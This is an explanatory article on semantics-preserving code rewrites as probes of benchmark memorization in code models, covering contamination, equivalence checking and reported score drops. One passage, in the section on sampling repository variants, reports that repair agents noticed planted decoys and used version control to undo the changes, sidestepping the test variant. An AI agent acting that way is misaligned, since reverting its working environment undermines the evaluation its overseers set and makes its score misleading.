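# Semantics-preserving code transformations as probes of code memorization

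## How could rewriting a program show that a model has memorized it?

A semantics-preserving transformation rewrites a program without changing its observable behaviour, for example by renaming every variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Researchers use these transformations to check whether a language model has memorized programs. They choose a programming test on which the model scores well, rewrite the programs in it and run the test again. If the score falls, they often take this as a sign that the model had recalled the original programs instead of working out the tasks.

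Whether rewriting a program can show that a model has memorized it depends a lot on what "memorized" means and on what else changes when the program's text changes.

### Training on public code

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split text into short pieces called tokens and adjust the model so that the token that actually comes next becomes a little more probable. Code models learn the same way from source code, much of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. According to *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026), the software company JetBrains trained its model on about 10.6 trillion tokens and went through the raw public code three times.

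Researchers measure how well such a model programs by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader. In the simplest kind, each task consists of a prompt (a short description, perhaps with the first line of the function to write) and some tests that run the model's code. HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, works like this. The pass rate is the share of answers that pass every test. Because a model gives different answers on different attempts, many papers report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is correct (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024, *The Fault in our Stars*).

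SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, is closer to real work. Each task gives the model a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of these tests fail before the problem is fixed and pass afterward, and the others check that the fix broke nothing else.

### Contamination

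SWE-bench draws on public projects, the sort of code that model developers collect for training. Benchmark tasks or their solutions can therefore end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating, which is called contamination. Bug fixes also appear in blogs and academic papers, as De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, and developers train on those too.

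Some developers try to filter benchmark solutions out of their training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training set that excludes the SWE-bench repositories, their forks, and any file containing a HumanEval solution. But filters can miss solutions. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for programs that matched benchmark solutions exactly in text or in structure. They found matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, although the Stack's makers had already run a text filter against HumanEval.

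In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model in OpenAI's audit could reproduce the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the new text pattern in the fix and the exact line numbers of the change.

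Testing a model on tasks from after its knowledge cutoff partly avoids the problem. The cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, so later tasks should be new to the model. However, the cutoff is imprecise. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, one up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" and another, the same or later, for the training data as a whole. For one model, these are August 2025 and January 2026. *Dated Data* (2024) traces further mismatches to near-duplicate documents and to old pages inside new web crawls. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that the safe bound is the model's release date.

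### What counts as memorization

A model that solves a task from its training data may have been able to solve it without having seen it. Siddiq and colleagues use a strict test, under which a model has memorized a snippet if some prompt makes it produce an identical one. But thousands of programmers write the same loop to add up a list, so a model that writes it too has not necessarily copied it.

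The usual remedy is a comparison with a model that never met the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorization of a text *x* as a difference:

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

Memorization here means solving or reproducing an item because it was in the training data, where a similar model that had not seen it would fail. One study measured this by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An odd press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models predicted it far better if it had been in their quarter. A stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04, because the data contained many near-copies and every model had seen something like it.

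Hardly anyone can train 400 copies of a large commercial model. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation, in which an earlier version of an open model, saved before its last stage of training, serves as the model not trained on the data. Outsiders can't do even that with closed models, so they have to look for traces of memorization.

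One sign of memorization is high likelihood, meaning that the model assigns a high probability to a text. Researchers usually report likelihood as negative log-likelihood or perplexity, both of which fall as the probability rises. A very low value on a benchmark's solution suggests that the solution was in the model's training data, but ordinary boilerplate also gets low values, so De Koning and colleagues treat the measure as supporting evidence, not proof.

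Rewriting the task is another way to look for a trace, and it needs nothing but the ability to run the model.

### The same program in different text

Researchers who look for copied code recognize four types of clone, or ways that two programs can count as versions of each other. Meeus and colleagues credit this scheme to Roy and Cordy (2007). A three-line function can illustrate the four types.

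```python
def sum_even(nums):
    evens = [n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0]
    return sum(evens)
```

- Type 1, layout changed: the same code with different spacing or an added comment.
- Type 2, names changed: `sum_even`, `nums`, `evens` and `n` become `kov`, `pra`, `wex` and `t`, and the structure stays as it was. Literal values such as the 2 may differ too.
- Type 3, statements changed: someone has added, removed or modified lines, for instance by printing the list before summing it.
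- Type 4, same behaviour in different code: a loop that keeps a running total and never builds a list.

*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) notes that the first two clone types are well defined but the last two are fuzzy, because people disagree about how similar the code must be. A clone can also behave differently from the original. For example, replacing the 0 in the function with a 1 produces a type 2 clone that adds up the odd numbers. A semantics-preserving transformation must produce a program that does exactly what the original did, and researchers need some way to check this for every variant they make.

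The types give a rough scale of how far a rewrite is from the original. Riddell and colleagues found a training program called `is_simple`, about graphs, with the same structure as a benchmark solution called `test_distinct`, about lists. A search for identical text would have missed the match. A model that had memorized the training program might or might not recognize the benchmark solution, and the probe depends on whether it does.

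### The argument behind the probe

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A model that has memorized a task has learned a link from that particular text to a solution, and the link weakens when the text changes.
2. The rewrite changes the text and leaves the task the same.
3. The variant is as hard as the original for a model that has seen neither.
4. The model passes the original and fails the variant.
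5. So the model's success on the original relied on its text, which it had met in training.

There is some support for premise 1. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Learned or Memorized?* by asking GPT-4o to complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text while corrupting more and more of the input. Performance collapsed abruptly on the poem and declined gradually on the news text. Premise 2 depends on careful engineering, and one can test it by running both programs.

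Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, identify premise 3 as the assumption that allows a lower score to be read as memorization. "Hard" here has to mean hard to pass, including everything the grader demands. It also has to mean hard for a model, although people usually judge difficulty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had four experienced programmers compare benchmark tasks with rewritten ones, which deliberately change the task to see whether a model falls back on the old solution. The reviewers rated 91% of the pairs on one benchmark and 79% on another as similar in difficulty. These ratings reflect difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models. A person barely notices whether a variable is called `evens` or `wex`, but the change may greatly affect a model trained on millions of sensibly named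 programs.

Without premise 3, the same numbers can be explained differently. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the originals and about 76% after either renaming or restructuring. They attributed the drop to brittleness, meaning failure on a rewritten program for reasons unrelated to having seen the original. Someone who already suspected contamination could have attributed it to memorization, and the two scores alone could not have ruled that out.

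### One function, three ways to lose the point

Suppose the benchmark task is now to repair `sum_even`. The model receives the function with the 0 replaced by a 1, and a failing test in which the function returns 4 instead of 2 for the list 1, 2, 3. The variant is the same broken function with its names changed to `kov`, `pra`, `wex` and `t`. The model repairs the original but not the variant.

The model may have memorized the fix. In that case, the broken function and its fix were in a public repository that was part of the training data, and the familiar text was enough for the model to reproduce the corrected line. When the names in the function are changed, the model can no longer reproduce it. The probe is meant to detect this kind of memorization.

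A model that had never seen the function in training could fail in the same way. In the original, a variable called `evens` appears next to a condition that selects odd numbers, and the mismatch reveals the bug. In the variant, no name refers to even numbers, so the model has to infer the intended behavior from the failing test. Strange names might confuse the model even if the intended behavior were stated in plain English. In both cases the drop in performance would be due to brittleness, and it would be as likely on tasks from last week as on old ones.

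A model may also fail on a rewritten program because the grader rejects a correct repair. In the simplest case, a test still calls `sum_even` after the function has been renamed `kov`. Careful researchers rename the tests too, but that does not always help, because some graders require names that the task never mentions. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description does not name, so many valid solutions fail. A model can sometimes guess such a name if it is a natural one. Bisharat and colleagues worked with TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent systems behave, and in one of their tasks the grader looks for a property called `TypeOK`, which is a common convention. After renaming, the grader looks for `Octvcq`, which even a skilled model could not guess.

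A little algebra keeps these causes apart. Let S be the pass rate of a model that trained on the tasks and U the pass rate of a similar model that did not, with *o* for the originals and *v* for the variants. The drop is the score on the originals minus the score on the variants, and for the first model it splits into parts:

S(*o*) − S(*v*) = (S(*o*) − U(*o*)) − (S(*v*) − U(*v*)) + (U(*o*) − U(*v*))

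The first bracket is the advantage that memorization gave the model on the original text. The second is the part of that advantage that remains after the rewrite. The last is how much the rewrite would lower the performance of a model that had not memorized the program, whether because the model is brittle or because of the grader. When the rewrite is a renaming, the last bracket is the drop caused by the new names, and Premise 3 amounts to setting it to zero.

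Suppose the first model, which has memorized the original programs, passes 60% of the originals and 50% of the variants, while the second, which has not, passes 40% and 35%. Memorization then adds 20 points on the originals and 15 on the variants, and the rewrite itself lowers the pass rate by 5 points. An outsider who can test only the first model sees only its 10-point drop.

### Why a steady score does not clear a model

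The middle bracket also explains why the probe can miss memorization. If the model's whole advantage from memorization survives the rewrite, and the rewrite doesn't otherwise lower its performance, the drop is zero no matter how much the model has memorized.

Advantages survive because a rewrite leaves so much unchanged. Renaming preserves a program's structure, so a model can still use a structure it remembers. In the tests by Bisharat and colleagues, the English descriptions kept most of their subject words and the names of famous algorithms such as Paxos, so a model could still have recognized the task from its description. More thorough rewrites change more, but Meeus and colleagues report functional memorization, in which a model reproduces the behaviour of its training code in different text. Premise 1 fails for this kind of memorization because it does not depend on the wording.

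Scores can also stay level after a rewrite because the model solved almost nothing to begin with. On the TLA+ benchmark that Bisharat and colleagues used, open-weight models pass at most 1% of the system specifications, so the team ran its renaming test on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.

A model may have trained on every task in a benchmark and be good enough to solve them all without having seen them. Its training data is contaminated, but its score on the variants does not change. By the counterfactual definition, it has memorized nothing that matters to the score, because a similar model that had not seen the tasks would also have passed.

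## How are equivalent versions made, and how is their equivalence checked?

If a rewrite breaks a program, every model fails on the variant, and the lower score has nothing to do with memorization. Researchers therefore have to define when two programs do the same thing and check their variants against that definition.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, give a strict definition. A transformation T preserves the semantics of a program P if, on every possible input, P and the rewritten program T(P)

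- return the same value or raise the same exception,
- have the same externally observable effects, and
- either both halt or both run forever.

Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so a team that rewrites code uses the project's test suite as a substitute. They count a rewrite as semantics-preserving if every test gives the same result before and after it. In a repair benchmark, the original contains a bug that makes some tests fail, and the variant has to fail the same ones. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, define a variant as equivalent if it gives the expected output for every example in the test suite.

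A rewrite can pass every test and still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to simplify or speed up programs from three benchmarks, and to return a program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. They then applied differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs, using 1,000 to 2,000 inputs per program. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. About 21% of these faulty rewrites passed all of the benchmark's tests. Having more tests did not help much. The tests missed 22% of the faulty rewrites on APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, and 21% on HumanEval, which has about 8.

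Fuzzing is a stronger check than a small test suite, but it doesn't prove equivalence. The fuzzer in *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tries up to 1,000 different inputs and favours those that reach new parts of either program. Among pairs of programs by different authors, it caught 92% of those that the benchmark's own tests showed to be non-equivalent. It compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a rewrite that differed only in the file it saved. Formal methods can prove that two programs are equivalent, but they do not scale to large programs.

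### One function, rewritten five ways

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables was the most common, used in 25 of the 28. Twelve publications inserted dead code, nine turned `for` loops into `while` loops and five reordered statements.

The function below can illustrate the main families. It averages the readings that are at least 0 and below a limit, and returns `None` if there are none.

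```python
def mean_valid(readings, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r >= 0 and r < limit:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
    else:
        return total / count
```

Consistent renaming gives each identifier one new name everywhere it occurs. The structure stays the same, so the result is a type 2 clone.

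```python
def avg_ok(samples, cap):
    acc = 0
    n = 0
    for x in samples:
        if x >= 0 and x < cap:
            acc = acc + x
            n = n + 1
    if n == 0:
        return None
    else:
        return acc / n
```

Reordering moves statements or operands that do not depend on each other. Here it reverses the order in which the two counters are initialized and updated, changes `r < limit` to `limit > r`, and swaps the operands of one addition. Since several lines now differ by more than a name, the result is a type 3 clone.

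```python
def mean_valid(readings, limit):
    count = 0
    total = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r >= 0 and limit > r:
            count = count + 1
            total = r + total
    if count == 0:
        return None
    else:
        return total / count
```

Control-flow rewriting changes how execution moves through the program. The next version replaces the `for` loop with a `while` loop, splits the `and` into two nested conditions and swaps the branches of the last `if`. It could count as a type 3 or type 4 clone, depending on how much similarity type 3 requires.

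```python
def mean_valid(readings, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(readings):
        r = readings[i]
        if r >= 0:
            if r < limit:
                total = total + r
                count = count + 1
        i = i + 1
    if not count == 0:
        return total / count
    else:
        return None
```

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska convert loops in this way, and for lists it works. But the original function also accepts a generator, a Python object that produces values one at a time and has no length. Given a generator, the original returns an average and the new version raises an error. Tests that only pass lists would never reveal the difference. Mahmud and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the collection for its next item until it runs out, which is what a `for` loop does internally:

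```python
    items = iter(readings)
    while True:
        try:
            r = next(items)
        except StopIteration:
            break
```

Dead code has no effect on the result. The version below adds a block that never runs and an unused string, which makes it a type 3 clone.

```python
def mean_valid(readings, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    if False:
        spare = 1
    note = "sensor range"
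    for r in readings:
        if r >= 0 and r < limit:
            total = total + r
            count = count + 1
    if count == 0:
        return None
    else:
        return total / count
```

Even code that never runs can change what a Python program does. Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere, including inside `if False`. If a dead block assigns to the name of a global variable that the function reads further down, that read will raise an error.

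Restyling rewrites code the way another programmer might express the same idea. Light restyling changes only spacing and comments, which gives a type 1 clone. Heavier restyling can replace the whole body, which gives a type 4 clone.

```python
def mean_valid(readings, limit):
    # Average the readings from 0 up to the limit.
    kept = [r for r in readings if 0 <= r < limit]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else None
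```

Most programmers would accept this as the same function, but it doesn't quite meet the strict definition. Since Python 3.12, the built-in `sum` has added floating-point numbers more accurately than a plain loop, so the two versions give slightly different totals for ten readings of 0.1.

### From text to tree and back

Editing a program as plain text can break it. For example, replacing `r` with `x` throughout `mean_valid` would also turn `return` into `xetuxn`. Rewriting tools therefore operate on a syntax tree, in which each node is a piece of the program (a loop, a comparison, a name) and its children are the parts of that piece. They work in four steps.

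1. Parse the source text into a tree.
2. Find the sites, meaning the nodes that match the rewrite's pattern and meet its safety conditions.
3. Replace each chosen node with its rewritten form.
4. Print the tree as source text again.

Python's standard library is enough to build a small example, which turns `r < limit` into `limit > r`:

```python
import ast

class MirrorLessThan(ast.NodeTransformer):
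    def visit_Compare(self, node):
        if len(node.ops) == 1 and isinstance(node.ops[0], ast.Lt):
            return ast.Compare(node.comparators[0], [ast.Gt()], [node.left])
        return node

tree = ast.parse(source)
print(ast.unparse(MirrorLessThan().visit(tree)))
```

The pattern matches a comparison with exactly one operator, `<`. Requiring a single operator excludes chains such as `0 < r < limit`, where swapping two operands would change the meaning.

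Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, represent a rewrite as a function *t*: R × X → X, which takes a parameter from the set R and a program from the set X and returns another program. For a renaming, the parameter is the new name. Mirroring a comparison needs no parameter. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) describes reordering statements as exchanging two subtrees.

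The replacement is usually short, but Mahmud and colleagues found the conditions for applying it safely much harder to write, because a Python file rarely states what type a variable has. For example, `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for strings. Their tool therefore swaps the sides of a `+` only if it can infer that both have a type for which the order doesn't matter. Their renamer is similarly cautious and skips function names, parameters, loop variables and any variable that a function assigns more than once.

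On `mean_valid`, these conditions would rule out renaming anything. The tool would also leave `total + r` alone, since `r` comes from the caller and could be anything. It could still mirror the comparisons, split the `and`, rewrite the loop and swap the final branches. A model that had memorized the function would be given a different structure with all the original names.

Less cautious rules often change what the code does. Hort and colleagues took 39 published transformations for C and C++ from four research projects that had shared their code, applied them to real functions and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what some function did. Researchers sometimes knowingly accept such a change. The 2020 study notes that one of its seven rewrites does not affect normal runs but alters how the program handles errors, which the strict definition forbids.

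### Sampling variants of a whole repository

A repair agent works on a whole repository, so researchers must choose which of thousands of possible sites to rewrite. Mahmud and colleagues choose the sites at random. For each variant, their sampler starts from a fresh copy of the repository and makes four random choices.

1. **Rewrites.** It draws 3 of the team's 14 rewrites.
2. **Files.** For each of these, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. One variant may therefore have a rewrite in a few files and another may have it in nearly all of them. The sampler always includes the files that the reference fix edits, because the agent has to work there.
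3. **Sites.** In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the matching sites.
4. **Keywords.** Two of the 14 rewrites plant decoys. One adds a method that does nothing, under a method name taken from the problem report. The other adds an unread string that also comes from the report. A language model extracts the candidate words once per task, and the sampler picks up to five for each kind of decoy.

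The team draws 20 variants of each task in this way. A typical variant changes about 7% of the lines of source code, not counting inserted lines. The sampler does not change the test files, so the same tests apply to the original and the variant.

The researchers also limit each decoy to ten files beyond those the fix edits. Without such limits, agents often noticed the tampering and used version control to undo all the changes. An agent that does this is back to working on the original task, so its score no longer measures anything about the variant.

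To check the 14 rewrites, the team applied each one separately, wherever it could be applied, in three projects and ran the full test suites. These contain 12,994 tests for SymPy (a library for symbolic mathematics), 10,060 for sqlfluff (a style checker for database queries) and 19,917 for xarray (a library for labelled arrays). No test result changed under any of the rewrites.

This is a more demanding check than most published rewrites have had, although it can't detect changes in code that the tests never run. The team also did not rerun the tests on each finished variant, reasoning that if every step preserves behaviour, a sequence of steps does too. That is right if each rewrite is safe on every program, including programs that other rewrites have altered. But the team tested each rewrite only on unaltered code from three projects, so they could have missed an unsafe combination.

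Other researchers search for variants that hurt a model's performance instead of drawing variants at random. Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose the rewrites and new names that most increase a model's error. *Auto-SPT* (2025) includes a step-by-step search for the combination of rewrites that is hardest for a clone detector, and requires an equivalence checker to approve the result. Such searches suit robustness tests because they estimate how badly a model can fail. They are less well suited to probing memorization, because the score on variants chosen for making the model fail will fall whether or not the model had memorized anything.

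Most of these methods began as robustness tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that rewrite programs and compare a model's outputs, and all 45 measured robustness. The approach is called metamorphic testing, after an older technique for testing software when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a programmer who can't say what a sine function should return for some *x* can still check that it returns the same value for π − *x*. Asgari and colleagues recommend that future studies report how natural the rewritten code looks and how often it compiles.

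### Rules or a language model

A researcher can also skip the rules and ask a language model to rewrite the program. This is quicker to set up and can restyle the code deeply, in ways that would be hard to write as a rule, but someone then has to check each variant separately. In the fuzzing experiment above, the best of the six models, GPT-4o, still changed the behaviour of about 19% of the programs. Newer models may well do better.

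In *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave Llama 3.1, a large open model, examples of a rewrite and had it write a rule that operates on the syntax tree, instead of rewriting the code itself. The model first described the rewrite in words, then wrote the rule. They ran the rule on ten examples and returned any errors to the model, for up to 50 rounds.

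They compared this with asking the same model to rewrite each program directly, using 16 kinds of rewrite in Python. The direct rewrites matched the expected program exactly 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the rules the model wrote. A direct rewrite that didn't match could still behave correctly, so the other 40% weren't necessarily broken. The main advantage of a rule is that it is easier to review. The rules averaged about 34 lines, and someone who has checked a rule can check the programs it produces less carefully.

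A reasonable compromise is to use a language model only for the parts that need judgment, such as choosing new names, and fixed rules for the structural changes.

### Keeping the code natural

An equivalent variant can still look unlike anything a programmer would write. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, give the example of a Java method whose parameter `val1` is renamed `b5saeqw1`. For the same study, ten developers judged more than a thousand rewrites of real Java bugs and considered 58.8% of them natural and 19.3% unnatural. Only about half of the inputs on which repair tools proved fragile came from natural rewrites, so the unnatural ones had made the tools look considerably more fragile than they would be in ordinary use.

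Naturalness is hard to define for code, and three of the four senior developers the team interviewed were unsure what it meant. The team also built an automatic measure that uses a language model to estimate how much less predictable code becomes after a rewrite. It separated natural from unnatural rewrites only moderately well, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

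In a memorization probe, odd replacement names can add to the drop in a model's performance because the model is brittle. Natural names have less of this effect, but they resemble the original more closely, so the model may still recognize the program. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. Mahmud and colleagues use synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, or five random letters if they can't find a suitable synonym.

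De Koning and colleagues' tool, CodeCocoon, rewrites Java programs. They prioritized naturalness, choosing its nine transformations from those that developers had rated as highly natural in a study by Le-Cong and colleagues.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename function | `int add(int a, int b)` | `int sum(int a, int b)` |
| Rename parameter | `void remove(int element)` | `void remove(int value)` |
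| Rename variable | `int total;` | `int result;` |
| For to while | `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { }` | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { i++; }` |
| Reverse if | `if (a) {doA();} else {doB();}` | `if (!a) {doB();} else {doA();}` |
| Nest else-if | `if (a) {doA();} else if (b) {doB();}` | `if (a) {doA();} else { if (b) {doB();} }` |
| Swap equality operands | `a == b` | `b == a` |
| Swap relational operands | `a > b` | `b < a` |
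| Expand increment | `i++` | `i += 1` |

CodeCocoon applies each rewrite wherever it fits, so a long function changes more than a short one. For variables and parameters, it prompts GPT-4o-mini for a synonym or acronym that suits the surrounding code. The structural rewrites preserve behavior only under certain conditions. In Java, for example, `x = i++` stores the old value of `i`, while `x = (i += 1)` stores the new one, so the last rewrite in the table is safe only where nothing uses the value of the expression.

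### Where renaming breaks Python

Renaming a local variable in a self-contained function does not change what the code does. In a Python repository, however, a name is often also used as data, and a tool that changes it only in the syntax tree will miss the other copies. The code still parses, so the error appears only when the affected line runs, and sometimes not even then.

- **Names looked up as strings.** The call `getattr(stats, "mean_valid")` finds a function by its name, and a configuration file may name a class in the same way. A renaming tool sees an ordinary string and leaves it alone. Functions such as `locals()`, which returns the current local variables with their names, let a program read even its local names as data.
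- **Keyword arguments.** A caller may write `mean_valid(data, limit=50)`. If the parameter is now `cap`, this call raises an error. The result is worse if the function has a default for `cap` and also accepts arbitrary extra keywords, because then Python accepts `limit=50`, the function ignores it and the program continues with the wrong limit.
- **Saved files keyed by name.** Python's `pickle` format stores an object together with the name of its class, so an old file won't load after the class has a new name. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, labels the saved weights of a model with the names of the model's parts. After a renaming, the labels in an old file no longer match. By default PyTorch reports the mismatch, but a program can switch this check off, and then the renamed part keeps its untrained starting values.
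- **Public interfaces that tests call.** As with `sum_even`, a test that still uses the old name fails.

Researchers can deal with the last problem by updating the names in the tests as well, or by leaving public names alone. De Koning and colleagues use text patterns to update function names in the tests and in the error traces that the model sees, and they check by hand that the occurrences their patterns skipped do not refer to the renamed function. Mahmud and colleagues rename only local variables. This protects the interface but leaves function, class and parameter names in place, and those may be among the strongest clues to where the code came from.

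## How far do scores fall when code is rewritten?

Published results range from gains on the rewritten programs to drops of 70 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from differences in the task, the kind of rewrite and how the researchers counted, and some of the largest drops look inflated.

### Early tests

Researchers rewrote programs to test neural networks before language models could write much useful code. The models of around 2020 were small and did narrow jobs, such as guessing a function's name from its body. According to Mahmud and colleagues, Yefet, Alon and Yahav attacked models of this kind in 2020 by renaming identifiers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined renaming identifiers, adding dead code and swapping operands, and found that models that guessed function names or summarized code were fragile too.

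*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to code generation. It gives the model a function to complete, alters the description, the function's first line or the syntax of the existing code, and measures how far accuracy falls.

### Predicting what a program returns

Most of the newer tests that ask a model for a single answer use output prediction. The model is given a program and an input and must predict what the program returns without running it. This task works well with rewritten code because the right answer stays the same, so the grader needs no changes.

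Two benchmarks appear repeatedly. CRUXEval has 800 short Python functions written by a language model, each with the uninformative name `f`. The output-prediction part of LiveCodeBench has 479 questions about 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a programming exercise site. These functions do more than CRUXEval's and have meaningful names.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 models on both, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They first stripped the comments and standardized the layout of every program, so their baseline excludes any effect of formatting. Then they applied seven kinds of change and asked the models to answer without intermediate steps. The table gives the average drop in points.

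| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names (`Var_1`, `f_1`) | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout form | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of the above | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False messages in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| A false hint about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

The first four rows are semantics-preserving transformations. The last three instead test whether a model is misled by false statements about the code. Comments don't affect behaviour, but an added print statement changes the program's output, so the result isn't equivalent to the original under the strict definition.

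Roundabout conditions barely lowered scores, although they make a program much more tedious for a person to read. Added code lowered scores more, and the three changes together lowered them by slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

### How much the names matter

In *CodeCrash*, renaming lowered scores more than three times as much on LiveCodeBench as on CRUXEval. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the function names, which are informative in LiveCodeBench but were already uninformative in CRUXEval. Some strong models lost the most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 16.8 points and DeepSeek V3 dropped 16.4, while Llama 3.1 70B, which started much lower, dropped 1.4.

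*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also found mostly small effects on CRUXEval. The paper proposes dynamic benchmarking, in which the evaluator generates fresh variants of an old benchmark instead of reusing text that models may have seen. Seven of the ten models lost between 1 and 3 points when the variables were renamed to `var1`, `var2` and so on, or to random strings. The other three, all versions of StarCoder2, an open code model not trained to follow instructions, lost between 5 and 21 points.

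The choice of new name also affects how far scores fall. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared four styles of renaming on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. It used only the more complex programs from LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, a benchmark of whole Python classes. These are the average drops in output prediction scores across the four models.

| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
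|---|---|---|
| Placeholders such as `class1` and `var2` | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from another field, such as `adrenaline_fd` | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| False names, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Replacing names with look-alike strings lowered scores the most on both benchmarks. A person would also struggle to trace a program whose variables all look alike, so this drop probably has a lot to do with telling the variables apart. False names, such as `compute_max` for a sum, lowered scores surprisingly little, and on LiveCodeBench the drop was smaller than with neutral placeholders. If the models had been guessing the output from the names, false names should have misled them badly.

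These figures are rough because only 37 ClassEval and 96 LiveCodeBench programs remained after filtering. Each ClassEval program therefore accounts for 2.7 points. Results also varied widely around the averages from model to model. With look-alike names on ClassEval, DeepSeek V3's score fell 20.7 points and GPT-4o's fell 1.9. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly higher on ClassEval with placeholders than with the original names.

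Names matter far more when the task is to say what the code is for. Le and colleagues also asked the models to summarize programs and had GPT-4o grade the summaries against a reference. For whole classes in ClassEval, renaming lowered GPT-4o's own score from 87.3 to 58.7 and the other three models' scores by 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o recognized one class as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but without them it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. Renaming hardly lowered summary scores on LiveCodeBench, probably because the variable names in its contest programs have a median length of about two characters and carry little information.

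Le and colleagues also tested for memory more directly. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for the same programs, chosen so that the correct output differed from the one in the published benchmark, and counted how often a model still gave the published output. On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o did this for 13 samples and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. The counts fell to 5 each with look-alike names, and to 2 and 3 respectively with false names. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench. The numbers are small, but these answers are hard to explain without memory. False names removed most of GPT-4o's published answers but lowered its LiveCodeBench score by only 0.6 points, which shows that memory and score are only loosely connected.

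### When renaming raises the score

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found instead that renaming raised most models' scores. They tested nine models on output prediction after replacing names in the programs with random strings. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the nine improved by 1.5 to 14.4 points, while Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%. On CRUXEval, the same eight improved by 1 to 11 points, and Gemini 3 fell by 10.5.

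Random strings are unlikely to make a program easier to understand, so the gain may come from the scoring. The researchers made up to two variants of each program and reported the share of distinct programs that a model got right. If solving either variant was enough, a model had two chances at a renamed program and one at the original. The test was also generous because most of the models had up to five attempts and were told when an answer was wrong.

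These details may also explain why two studies of GPT-5.2 disagree. Spiess and colleagues found that its score fell by more than 20 points after renaming, while Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that it rose slightly on both benchmarks. When a model is allowed to correct itself four times, its final score can hide many of its initial errors.

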